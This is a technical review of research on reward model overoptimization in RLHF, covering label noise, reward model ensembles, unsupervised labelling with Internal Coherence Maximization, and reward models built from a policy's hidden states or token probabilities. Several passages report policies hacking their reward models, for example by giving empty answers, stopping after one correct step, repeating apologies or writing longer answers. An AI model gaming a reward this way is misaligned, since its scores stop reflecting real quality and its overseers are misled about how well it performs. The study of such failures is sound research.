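The headline agreement rates don't show this. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, and another person did so 66% of the time. But people often disagreed because human verdicts vary, whereas GPT-4 would mostly have given the same verdict if asked again. The comparison also slightly favoured GPT-4, because the researchers had dropped a crowdworker whose labels matched GPT-4's only about half the time.

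Human and simulated judges both favoured longer responses, so if some of that preference was a mistake, neither would have detected it. People preferred the longer response 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators 64%. Choosing the best of 16 responses roughly doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters.

The researchers did ask people to judge PPO policies trained on simulated labels, though only at one early point in training for each.

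| Policy | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| Before training on preferences | 44% |
| PPO with human labels | 55% |
| PPO with GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| PPO with noisy simulated labels | 43% |

Human evaluators' ratings showed a gain of 6 points with GPT-4 labels and 11 points with human labels, a difference of only about two standard errors. These results also come from a single point in training, so they can't show whether human approval would have fallen later, which a test for overoptimization needs to measure.

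The result for noisy simulated labels suggests more clearly that a judge can overrate a model trained on labels that reflect the judge's own preferences. According to the simulated annotators, PPO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, but human judges saw no improvement. GPT-4 could likewise be too favourable when judging the model trained on its own labels.

### Does inconsistency cause overoptimization?

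Dubois and colleagues suspected that inconsistent human labels partly caused the overoptimization. People disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgments, which makes the reward model less accurate. To test this, they varied the random label flips and the use of 13 annotators separately, and ran best-of-n with each combination. Without flips, the win rate kept rising for both GPT-4 alone and the pool of 13. With 25% of labels flipped, it rose and then fell for the pool, and seemed to do the same for GPT-4 alone. Across flip rates of 17.5%, 25% and 35%, the decline first appeared at 25%, and overoptimization generally grew with the flip rate.

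GPT-4 labels with enough random errors also seem to allow overoptimization, even when the judge is simulated. Using a model to produce the labels therefore does not by itself protect a reward model.

The evidence about people is weaker. The researchers chose a 25% flip rate because it was the lowest they tried that produced overoptimization, so the resemblance to the human curve is partly a result of that choice. Their measurements of inconsistency fit the explanation but do not test it closely, because people (35%) fall between the pool without flips (26%), which did not overoptimize, and the pool with flips (43%), which did.

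Random flips do not change which response the labels favour on average. If a source prefers a response with probability P, flipping a quarter of its labels changes this to

0.25 + 0.5P

which is above one half whenever P is. But the flips halve the lead. A 70% preference becomes a 60% preference, and it takes about four times as many labels to measure a lead half the size equally well. By this rough calculation, 10,000 labels with flips are worth about 2,500 without them. That is close to the 2,000 below which the reward models of Gao and colleagues were barely better than chance, though in a different setting.

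*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) measured how such noise affects a reward model's accuracy. Making half of the labels arbitrary, roughly equivalent to flipping a quarter of them, lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 84% to 76%. The noise in AlpacaFarm's labels therefore probably made the reward model less accurate as well as making the labeller less consistent. To isolate the effect of consistency, an experiment would need inconsistent labels that match the consistent ones in accuracy.

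Lower accuracy alone need not make quality fall, since independent, normally distributed errors only reduce the gain from optimization. Flipped labels make quality fall only if they lead the reward model to give high scores to particular kinds of bad responses. This could happen because, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), reward models trained on noisy preferences tend to memorize erroneous patterns.

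### What an ensemble reveals about noise

An experiment with several copies of each reward model supports this account. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. Their gold reward model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences. The gold model labelled pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and the researchers trained much smaller proxy reward models on 46,000 of these labels, either unchanged or with 25% flipped.

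Best-of-n overoptimized with flips, but without them the researchers found overoptimization hard to observe, even at n = 12,500 (about 8.4 nats). This agrees with AlpacaFarm and extends the range of n, using a gold model fitted to human preferences instead of GPT-4.

Coste and colleagues trained five copies of each proxy on identical labels, varying only the random seed. They then combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for differences among the scores. With noisy labels, the copies' scores differed much more from the start. As PPO optimized the average score, the differences grew about 2.5-fold. The copies were trained on the same flipped labels, so they must have generalized from them differently, and the policy moved toward responses where their scores differed.

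With noisy labels, best-of-n still overoptimized against the average score, but not against the lowest score or the penalized average. Ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single reward model by up to about 75% with noisy labels and 30% with clean ones. They can therefore repair much of the damage from random label flips, because the reward models in an ensemble make different mistakes. If a labeller consistently prefers a certain kind of bad response, all five reward models are likely to learn that preference, and no way of combining their scores would remove it.

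Validation loss would not have identified the reward models vulnerable to overoptimization. Among the five copies trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were.

However, overoptimization can happen without noise. The labels in the experiment by Gao and colleagues contained none, and gold reward still fell. Noise seems to make the decline start sooner.

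A systematic mismatch between the proxy reward and the true reward can also cause overoptimization. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, scored 60,000 responses to one prompt with a proxy reward model. They defined the true reward to equal that score, except among the highest-scoring responses, where it fell as the score rose. As n increased, best-of-n first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to optimize ROUGE, a fixed formula that measures a summary's overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE uses no labels, so it has no label noise, but human approval of the summaries peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward models.

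Human labelling errors are partly random and partly predictable. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, noise is common in preference datasets whoever labelled them, and disagreement is typically higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. Flipping labels at random doesn't reproduce this pattern or any consistent bias.

### How much extra cheap labels can help

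AlpacaFarm's human labels cost about $3,000, or $300 per thousand. Its noisy simulated labels cost $6 per thousand, so the same budget would have bought 500,000 of them. The scaling law of Aouad and colleagues gives an idea of how much that many labels could help. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in gold reward is of the order of √min{log M, K}, so M and K each limit the gain.

The KL ceiling comes from comparing the trained policy with one chosen without information about the rewards. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of that baseline can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This is consistent with an early result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which reported that reward rose roughly in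 proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, although it measured reward with a reward model fitted to human labels.

The data ceiling exists because the policy can do no better than pick the best of the 2M or fewer responses in the comparisons. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies at most σ√(2 log N) above the average, and this bound grows very slowly with N.

Going from 5,000 to 50,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.92 to 3.29, about 13%, and adds only 2.3 nats to the KL budget the data can support. Replacing 10,000 human labels with 500,000 simulated ones would raise √(log M) by about 19%.

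Random errors make the guaranteed gain smaller but do not change the form of this law, so the gain still grows with √(log M). To show that a gain of this order is achievable, Aouad and colleagues considered a set of about √(2M) responses and compared every pair. Each response is then in many comparisons, so the errors average out in its share of wins. Their runs on noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the gold model's ranking, are consistent with this growth.

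That error rate is higher than AlpacaFarm's 25%, but the errors were milder because they fell mostly on close pairs. Aouad and colleagues drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model, which gave a pair two points apart a 12% chance of the wrong label and a pair 0.2 points apart a 45% chance. AlpacaFarm's flips affected obvious and close pairs equally.

Averaging cancels errors only if they are independent, so more GPT-4 labels would not correct a mistake that GPT-4 makes consistently. In the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, the gold model was also the labeller, so their law describes improvement as scored by the labeller. When people judged the results, GPT-4 labels produced only about half the gain of human labels, and more GPT-4 labels would not necessarily close that gap.

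Mixing the two kinds of labels might help. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines many model labels with a small number of human ones. But one of its tests simulates the model labels by flipping 40% of correct labels at random. GPT-4's labels in AlpacaFarm had nearly the opposite problem, since they were consistent with each other but often differed from the human majority.

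### Comparisons since AlpacaFarm

Later studies have mostly compared human and model labels by the quality of the policies they produce. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) is an early example. Liu and colleagues conclude from such studies that model labels can match human labels on summarization and dialogue at a much lower cost. They also warn that bias or overconfidence in the labelling model can distort what the policy learns.

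Two reward models can produce equally good policies even if one is easier to exploit. The training objective in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* can include a KL penalty, which is intended to keep the policy from drifting toward poor text that scores highly. If the policy never reaches the point where either reward model begins to fail, the two policies may look equally good even though one reward model would have failed much sooner than the other.

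The newer experiments that track gold reward as optimization increases have not compared human labels with model labels. Khalaf and colleagues also repeated the setup of Coste and colleagues, with and without flipped labels, but they used a reward model as the labeller, as did Aouad and colleagues. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training to future work. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had people and a current language model label the same responses, trained a reward model on each set of labels, optimized equally hard against both, and asked people to judge the results as optimization increased.

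## A Claude assistant trained on an unsupervised reward model

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by researchers at Anthropic and several other institutions, compares human labels with a model's own labels at production scale, though without human judges. The researchers trained two assistants from the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. One assistant's reward model learned from human labels, and the other's from labels the base model produced. The two assistants scored about equally on average, and the one with the unsupervised reward model learned up to 2.5 times faster.

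A policy's own judgments can therefore be good enough to train a capable assistant. Whether they also make a reward model harder to exploit is unknown, because the researchers did not plot quality against KL divergence or continue either run until quality fell. Reward hacking did occur in a later experiment on mathematical reasoning, where an unsupervised reward model remained reliable for longer than one trained on human labels.

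### How the model labels its own data

The labelling method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts from a set of claims such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". The model has to mark each claim as true or false.

To measure how well the model can predict the labels from one another, the researchers hide one label, show the model all the other claims with their labels, and record the probability that it gives to the hidden label. They do this for every claim and add up the logarithms. The result is the mutual predictability of the labelled dataset D:

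P(D) = Σ log p(label i | claim i, all the other labelled claims)

Labels can be easy to predict without being informative. If every claim in the prompt has the label "true", the model will tend to predict "true" for the next one as well. ICM therefore also counts logical contradictions, I(D). Two solutions to the same mathematics problem cannot both be correct if their final answers differ, and A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. The overall score is

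U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α is a weight that the researchers set between 20 and 50.

The number of possible labellings doubles with every claim, so nobody can check them all. The researchers use a search based on simulated annealing, a technique that accepts some steps in the wrong direction early on to avoid getting stuck:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick a claim, preferably one with a logical connection to claims that already have labels, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
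3. Repair contradictions. For a contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of labels and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by Δ, keep it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2.

Over time, the search becomes much less likely to keep a label that lowers U. With α = 50, adding a label to which the model assigns 90% probability lowers U by about 5.3, unless the new label makes others easier to predict. Under the published formula for T, the search keeps such a label 59% of the time at the first step and about 1% of the time at step 2,560. It can also return to labelled claims and correct their labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy dropped only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong.

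### An example with four statements

The paper illustrates the score with four statements whose best labels are false, true, false and true. Two sums, each with a wrong and a right answer, give the same pattern:

1. 7 + 5 = 13
2. 7 + 5 = 12
3. 9 + 6 = 14
4. 9 + 6 = 15

The table uses α = 50 and invented probabilities. I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each direction.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
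|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| All true | 0.5, 0.95, 0.5, 0.95 | −1.49 | 4 | −78 |
| All false | 0.95, 0.4, 0.95, 0.4 | −1.94 | 0 | −97 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | −4.82 | 0 | −241 |

The correct labels score highest because the model can do some arithmetic and predicts wrong labels poorly. Mutual predictability has to exclude the last two rows, because they do not break the rule that two different answers cannot both be true.

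Contradictions account for only 4 of the 78 points that the all-true labelling loses. If the model copied the surrounding labels more readily and gave each "true" a probability of 0.95, that labelling would score −14 and beat the correct one. The repair step therefore matters, and the researchers found that the penalty alone left many contradictions. On Alpaca, a dataset of preference comparisons, a search without the consistency rules almost always gave every example the same label.

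### Labelling long conversations

A single example of production data can run to thousands of tokens, which makes it impractical to fit every labelled example into one prompt, so the researchers designed a variant that uses fine-tuning. The base model first labels the whole dataset. They then split the data into parts, fine-tune a copy of the model on all parts but one, and use it to relabel the part they left out. They do this for every part, merge the new labels and repeat. When labels contradict each other, they keep the one with the highest probability and change the others to be consistent with it.

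This variant still predicts each label from others, but it drops the annealing search and starts from the base model's initial labels for every example. In the original version, starting that way often trapped the search in a poor solution, so errors in those labels may be harder to remove than the original version's results suggest.

### How good the labels are

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on labels from several sources and measured their accuracy on new examples.

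| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% (correct labels) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognizing true answers (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% (correct labels) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 65.5% (human labels) | 65.2% | 68.0% |

Alpaca is the closest of these tasks to reward modelling. ICM's lead over human labels there is about 23 of the 933 test pairs. The human training data had one label per pair, while the test used the majority vote of four people. AlpacaFarm showed that one person's label is a noisy predictor of the majority vote, so ICM beat noisy human labels, and more careful ones would have been harder to beat.

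Some of ICM's advantage over equally accurate labels with random mistakes may have come from the format of the prompt. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later found in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that on Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example did almost as well as prompts with correctly labelled examples. The original prompts also ended in a stray space, which makes Llama models more likely to predict a number next. Removing the space helped prompts with random labels more than prompts with no examples.

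Shrivastava and colleagues also questioned whether ICM's search is necessary. On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on the base model's own first answers, with contradictions removed, worked almost as well as fine-tuning on correct labels. It worked less well on TruthfulQA, but ICM's score there may be inflated because the consistency rule for that dataset shows which answers to a question share a label, so one obviously false answer can reveal the labels of the others.

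In a later run of the original ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. The original researchers confirmed that the settings matched theirs. Without correct labels to measure accuracy against, a user would not know when to stop the search. The finding that base models can label these datasets well has held up, but the evidence that ICM's search is the reason is weaker.

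These results also come from small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues used over ten times as many examples from GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 percentage points, but the unsupervised methods they tested mostly gained nothing, and some fell to near chance. They did not test ICM itself at that scale.

### Two reward models for Claude 4 Sonnet

For the main experiment, the Claude 4 Sonnet base model labelled 5,000 comparisons. The researchers trained an unsupervised reward model on these labels and a second reward model on production-grade human labels for the same data. They then used each reward model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, each episode being one scored attempt by the policy. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, a larger model in the same series, scored the two assistants. The assistant trained with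 the unsupervised reward model did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

The researchers also tested reward models on RewardBench. When ICM labelled 5,000 comparisons, the reward model based on the older Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked 69% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than its counterpart trained on human labels. The one based on Claude 4 Sonnet reached 79%, but human labels did better on average. However, the Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 unsupervised labels beat the one trained on only 512 human labels by 6%. A developer with many unlabelled comparisons and few reliable labellers could therefore gain from a model's own labels, even if the same number of human labels would work better.

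For Sonnet, the less accurate reward model produced an equally good assistant. Human labels gave the Sonnet reward model a large lead on a difficult set of mathematics comparisons, where most of the other reward models were near chance, and the assistant trained with human labels was better at mathematics. Human labels gave a similar lead on a set of difficult chat comparisons, but the assistant trained on the unsupervised reward model was better at chat. This agrees with the earlier finding that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs predicts only part of how much a policy improves.

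The choice of evaluator limits what can be concluded from the equal averages. Opus may share some of Sonnet's misjudgments, which would favour the assistant trained on Sonnet's labels. If the Opus reward model was trained on human preferences, it may also share the human labellers' misjudgments, which would favour the other assistant. These two biases could cancel out. Both reward models also came from the same network as the policy, so the experiment compares sources of labels and cannot show whether a policy's own features make a reward model easier to exploit. The researchers did not test another policy, so they cannot tell whether Sonnet's labels suit Sonnet in particular.

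An earlier version of the paper described a similar experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the policy, but the initial labels came from the older Claude 3 Haiku, a mismatch the researchers called an oversight. Claude 3 Haiku labelled about 6,000 comparisons with ICM, and a first reward model trained on them labelled the rest of a dataset of nearly 400,000. The resulting unsupervised reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for the one trained on human labels. After 20,000 episodes, the assistant trained with the unsupervised reward model won 60% of comparisons against the assistant trained with the human-labelled one, as judged by the reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

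Unsupervised labels did at least as well when they came from an older related model as when they came from the policy's own base model. The two experiments differed in too many other ways for this to be a test, but nothing in the comparison suggests that the labeller has to be the policy itself. The gain was modest, since winning 60% of comparisons is a lead of 0.4 points under the Bradley-Terry model, while the released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92%, a lead of 2.4 points.

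### What faster learning could mean

Faster learning might seem to show that a policy learns more easily from its own concepts. It could also be a matter of scale. Doubling every score has the same effect on the training objective as halving the KL penalty:

2 · (average reward) − τ · KL = 2 · [average reward − (τ/2) · KL]

The policy then moves further from its starting point even though the reward model ranks every response exactly as before.

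Consistent labels tend to produce larger differences between scores. Suppose one kind of response is better than another, but a quarter of the labels are reversed. The score difference that best fits those labels is log(0.75/0.25), or 1.1 points. If only 5% are reversed, it rises to log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9 points. ICM selects for predictable labels, so it could easily have this effect. Some training setups rescale rewards, which would remove the effect.

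In a forum discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, one reader worried that an overconfident reward model would invite reward hacking. Another replied that multiplying all the scores by a constant cannot make the problem worse, because hacking happens when a reward model prefers bad responses to good ones. Scaling does leave the rankings unchanged, so best-of-n would select the same responses. But in reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty, larger scores move the policy further from its starting point, so it sooner reaches responses that the reward model misjudges.

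If the unsupervised reward model gives a better signal, its assistant should be better at the same KL divergence, not only after the same number of episodes. In the formula of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, α would be larger or β smaller. If the reward model only moved the policy faster, both assistants would follow the same curve, and the faster one would also begin to decline earlier. For example, if quality with human labels peaked after a million episodes, a policy moving 2.5 times as fast would peak after 400,000, and a run of 250,000 episodes would end before either peak.

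### Whether the labels follow the intended concept

ICM's labels may also be coherent but about the wrong thing. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, raised this objection against an earlier method, contrast-consistent search, which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) had introduced. That method completes each question with both "Yes" and "No", and trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimizes

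[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero if one of them is zero. The hope was that few features other than truth would behave this way.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can minimize the loss. Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Both terms of the loss are then zero, even if the feature is whether the question has an even number of letters. The proof shows that such solutions exist, but not which one training will find.

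Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues suggest that unsupervised training finds whichever feature is most prominent. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Several unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the classifiers had learned to detect the added word instead. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods learned her opinion. In a more realistic version, the prompts described Alice's views only in general terms, but almost half of the classifiers trained with contrast-consistent search still detected them. Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have similar trouble, because a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

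*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* argues that mutual predictability addresses this problem. ICM was far more accurate than contrast-consistent search on all three tasks (68% against 53% on Alpaca), and mutual predictability does exclude features that a model cannot pick up from examples, such as the number of letters. But a prominent feature is easy to pick up from examples. Suppose the model can predict labels based on Alice's opinion with probability 0.99 and labels based on the review's actual sentiment with probability 0.95. For 100 reviews, P(D) is −1.0 for Alice's opinion and −5.1 for sentiment. Neither set of labels contains a contradiction, so ICM would give the labels based on Alice's opinion a higher score.

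The experiments by Canavan and colleagues support this concern, although they did not test ICM itself or any fine-tuning. The note about a character's agreement with a mathematics solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points and a different verb tense by less than 2, which fits the idea that the most prominent features reduce accuracy most. The methods also assigned about as much confidence to political value judgments as to mathematics solutions. Many preference comparisons have no clear right answer either, and a reward model trained on confident labels for those would learn the labeller's leanings. The methods were also weak on datasets in which nearly all claims are true, but this matters less here because every comparison can appear in both orders, which makes exactly half of the claims true.

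A prominent feature is a particular danger in a reward model because training pushes the policy toward responses that have it. If a base model wrongly labels agreement with the user as helpfulness, training will reward agreement, and the policy can easily produce more of it.

ICM's failure to discover a preference for poems about the sun is the opposite problem, in which the intended concept is not prominent enough. Llama might have found sun-based labels easy to predict if someone had supplied them, but the researchers told it only to judge which poem was better, so nothing in the task led the search toward those labels. In the first Claude experiment, people still chose the concept by instructing the model to pick the response that was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers also say that people need to check whether a model interprets such instructions as intended.

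In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical explanation of why coherence helps. They treat ICM and related methods as searches for behaviour that is easy to compress and predict, and show that this is equivalent to favouring short descriptions. They prove that, among methods of this kind, using a pretrained model to judge simplicity optimizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The practical value of this bound depends on whether the concept people want is simple for the model. Sentiment and correct arithmetic probably are, but a preference for poems that mention the sun, rather than for poems that are good in general, is not.

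### Moral judgments

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions, where people often disagree about the right label. On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for all four base models. Accuracy varied more across ethical frameworks. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it rose from 67% to 96% on common-sense morality but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which outcome was more pleasant. The correct answers came from human judgments, so these figures measure agreement with the annotators.

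They also measured social bias by asking whether 213 groups of people have each of 38 rights. Base models gave wrong answers 12% of the time, chat models 10% and ICM 4%. This test suits ICM unusually well because the correct label for each right is the same for every group, and ICM explicitly favours labels that are predictable from one another. ICM's lower error rate may therefore reflect this pattern in the test as much as moral judgment.

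Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the reward model experiment on a smaller scale. ICM labelled 4,000 examples, a first reward model based on Mistral labelled the rest of the roughly 199,000, and a final reward model was trained on all of them. Its accuracy was between 71% and 75%, close to that of a reward model with human labels. After 10,000 episodes, the policy trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons with the policy trained on human labels. As with Claude 4 Sonnet, the unsupervised reward model did better in training than its accuracy would suggest. But the description of the run does not name the judge for these comparisons, and a judge that shared the reward model's preferences could account for much of the lead. The researchers report only the final comparison, which gives little evidence about overoptimization.

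### An unsupervised reward model under stronger optimization

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) came closer to measuring exploitability. It studied process reward models for mathematics, which score each step of a solution instead of the final answer. The researchers gave their labelling model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, about 13 solutions at a time. For each possible position of the first mistake, they combined the model's probabilities of marking the earlier steps correct and that step incorrect. As in ICM, the labels for some solutions served as examples for others, and the researchers had to add a correction to stop all solutions from getting the same label.

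They trained one process reward model on these judgments and another on benchmark step labels for the same solutions, starting from the same network. When used to choose the best of eight solutions, the two models gave average accuracies of 60.1% and 60.0%. But best-of-8 selection corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1.2 nats from the original policy. Reinforcement learning optimized much harder against the reward models, and the results then differed greatly.

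| Policy | Reward model with benchmark labels | Unsupervised reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacked around iteration 30 | Hacked around iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed before iteration 50 | No signs of hacking in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred iterations | No signs of hacking in 532 iterations |

The two reward models also failed in different ways with Qwen2.5-7B. The policy learned to give empty or nonsensical answers under the one with benchmark labels, and to write a single sensible step and stop under the unsupervised one. A single correct step contains no mistakes, so it can earn a high reward for error-free steps without solving the problem. That failure has more to do with what the reward measures than with wrong labels, whereas high scores for empty answers are plainly mistakes on unfamiliar responses.

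Gadetsky and colleagues had trained the unsupervised reward model with reinforcement learning and the other with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the difference could have come from either the labels or the training method. To find out which, they used supervised fine-tuning to train another reward model on the unsupervised model's labels. This model also avoided the trivial hacking, which suggests that the difference came from the labels.

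This is the strongest evidence so far that model-made labels can make a reward model harder to exploit, because the reward models were nearly equally accurate at choosing among solutions and the gold reward came from known correct answers. The evidence is less closely connected to a policy's own concepts, because the labeller was a larger, related model that had already gone through instruction training, although without labels for individual reasoning steps. The advantage could come from labels that are smoother or easier to learn, in which case an unrelated model's labels might work just as well. The policy trained with the unsupervised reward model also stayed closer to its starting point, so it may have started hacking later partly because it changed more slowly.

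## Reward models that read the policy's internal representations

A reward model can use a policy's concepts more directly than by learning from its labels if it computes scores from the policy's hidden states or from the probabilities the policy assigns to its own words. Both kinds of reward have improved policies, at least at first. Experiments with confidence-based rewards, which use the probabilities, have run long enough to show quality rising and then falling. No experiment has shown a comparable rise and fall for rewards based on hidden states, or tested whether a reward model is harder to exploit when it uses the policy's own hidden states than when it uses another model's.

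### How R2M uses hidden states

R2M, the method of *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, adds the policy's hidden states to an otherwise ordinary reward model. An ordinary reward model computes its score from an internal summary of the prompt and response. In R2M, a small attention module produces a second summary from the policy's last-layer hidden states. The score comes from a mixture of the two:

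ω · (reward model's own summary) + (1 − ω) · (summary of the policy's states)

The weight ω starts at 1 and falls during training, but never below 0.6 for a Llama policy or 0.7 for a Qwen policy. The policy's states therefore make up at most 40% of the mixture.

The reward model also changes with the policy. After each policy update, the researchers treat the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a preference pair. They collect the updated policy's hidden states for these responses, then train the attention module and the scoring head on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term encourages more varied scores within a group. The rest of the reward model stays frozen.

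These updates use no outside judgment, unlike the rounds of fresh human feedback that Gao and colleagues had in mind. If an exploit gets the highest score in its group, the update treats it as the preferred response and tends to widen the gap between its score and the others.

### Hidden states or fresh updates?

The researchers tested several partial versions of R2M. The results below are for RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. The dialogue figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge. For summaries, GPT-4 compared the policy's output with a reference summary.

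| Reward model | Llama 3 8B, dialogue | Qwen2.5 3B, dialogue | Pythia 2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 22.9% | 15.5% | 42.3% |
| Ordinary, frozen | 28.4% | 21.9% | 75.3% |
| Updated scoring head, no policy states | 31.0% | 23.2% | 66.9% |
| Policy states, no updates | 24.4% | 15.8% | 50.6% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% | 24.8% | 81.6% |

Updating only the scoring head gave the Llama policy 2.6 points of R2M's 6.1-point gain. It gave Qwen a similar share, but made summaries worse. Adding hidden states without updates hurt performance in all three settings, probably because the reward model had not learned to interpret them. Replacing the Llama policy's hidden states with random noise of the same mean and variance lowered the win rate to 25.4%. The extra module therefore doesn't help by itself, and the gain seems to depend on both informative states and updates.

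It is less clear whether the hidden states have to come from the policy. Any capable language model's hidden states contain information about a response, so R2M might work as well with states from an unrelated model or a frozen copy of the starting policy, but the researchers tested neither. The version that updated only the scoring head also used scores from before each policy update, whereas R2M recomputed them, so the hidden states were not the only difference between the two.

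### Did R2M reduce overoptimization?

The researchers argue that it did, because R2M's policies moved further from their starting point in KL divergence and still had higher win rates. But they did not plot win rates against KL divergence. The policies trained with the ordinary reward model also finished with win rates well above where they started, and there is no sign that those win rates had peaked and begun to fall. R2M may simply have given its policies a better reward.

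Policies often raise a reward model's score by writing longer answers, so the smaller increases in length with R2M are some evidence that it was exploited less. The Llama policy's answers grew by 287 characters with the ordinary reward model and by 112 with R2M. For Qwen, the increases were 956 and 693 characters. R2M also became more accurate on held-out preference pairs, reaching 77% to 79% compared with 72% for the ordinary reward model, although accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor predictor of how easily a policy can exploit a reward model.

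The paper illustrates overoptimization with an ordinary reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy learned to keep apologizing, and training collapsed. There is no matching run with R2M to show whether R2M would have prevented the collapse.

The policy's hidden states might help a reward model recognize hacked responses. The researchers sorted responses by hand into hacked and normal ones and measured how similar their hidden states were. The average similarity was 0.67 among hacked responses, 0.75 among normal ones and 0.45 between the two groups. But the text of hacked responses also differs from that of normal ones, so another model's hidden states might separate the two groups equally well.

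The theoretical argument for R2M is also limited. The researchers derive an upper limit on the reward model's average error:

√(1 − γ) · C + D · L

Here γ measures how close the combined representation is to an ideal one, D is how far the policy's responses have shifted, and C and L are constants. For an ordinary reward model, the first term is C, and the second term, which covers the shift in responses, is the same as R2M's. R2M's limit is therefore lower if γ is above zero, but a lower limit does not guarantee a smaller error.

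### Rewards from token probabilities

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, obtained a reward from a language model's probabilities without any preference labels. They treat next-token training as a way to infer what reward the writers of the training text were pursuing. For a response y to a prompt x, this gives

r(x, y) = α log π̂(y | x) + V(x)

where π̂ is a frozen language model, α is a constant and V depends only on the prompt. When two responses answer the same prompt, V cancels, and the one the model finds more probable gets the higher reward.

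If π̂ is also the starting policy, training with a KL penalty of strength τ has a simple optimum, in which each response's probability is proportional to

π̂(y | x)^(1 + α/τ)

Suppose a model gives one response with probability 60% and another with probability 40%. If τ equals α, the optimum squares these probabilities and rescales them to 69% and 31%. If τ is a tenth of α, the first response's probability rises to 99%. This improves the model's accuracy only if the first response is correct, and otherwise reduces it, because the reward contains no information that could reverse the model's preference. Li and colleagues also warn that training could amplify a model's existing biases.

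The reward also favours short responses. If every token has a probability of 80%, a 100-token response has a log-probability of about −22, and a 200-token response has one of about −45.

Li and colleagues used a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to train the same model on mathematics problems. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. They report scores only before and after training, so we can't tell whether accuracy peaked partway through. In their example, the original model drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gave a concise solution. Some of the gain may therefore come from suppressing rambling, which a preference for probable text would do, rather than from better reasoning.

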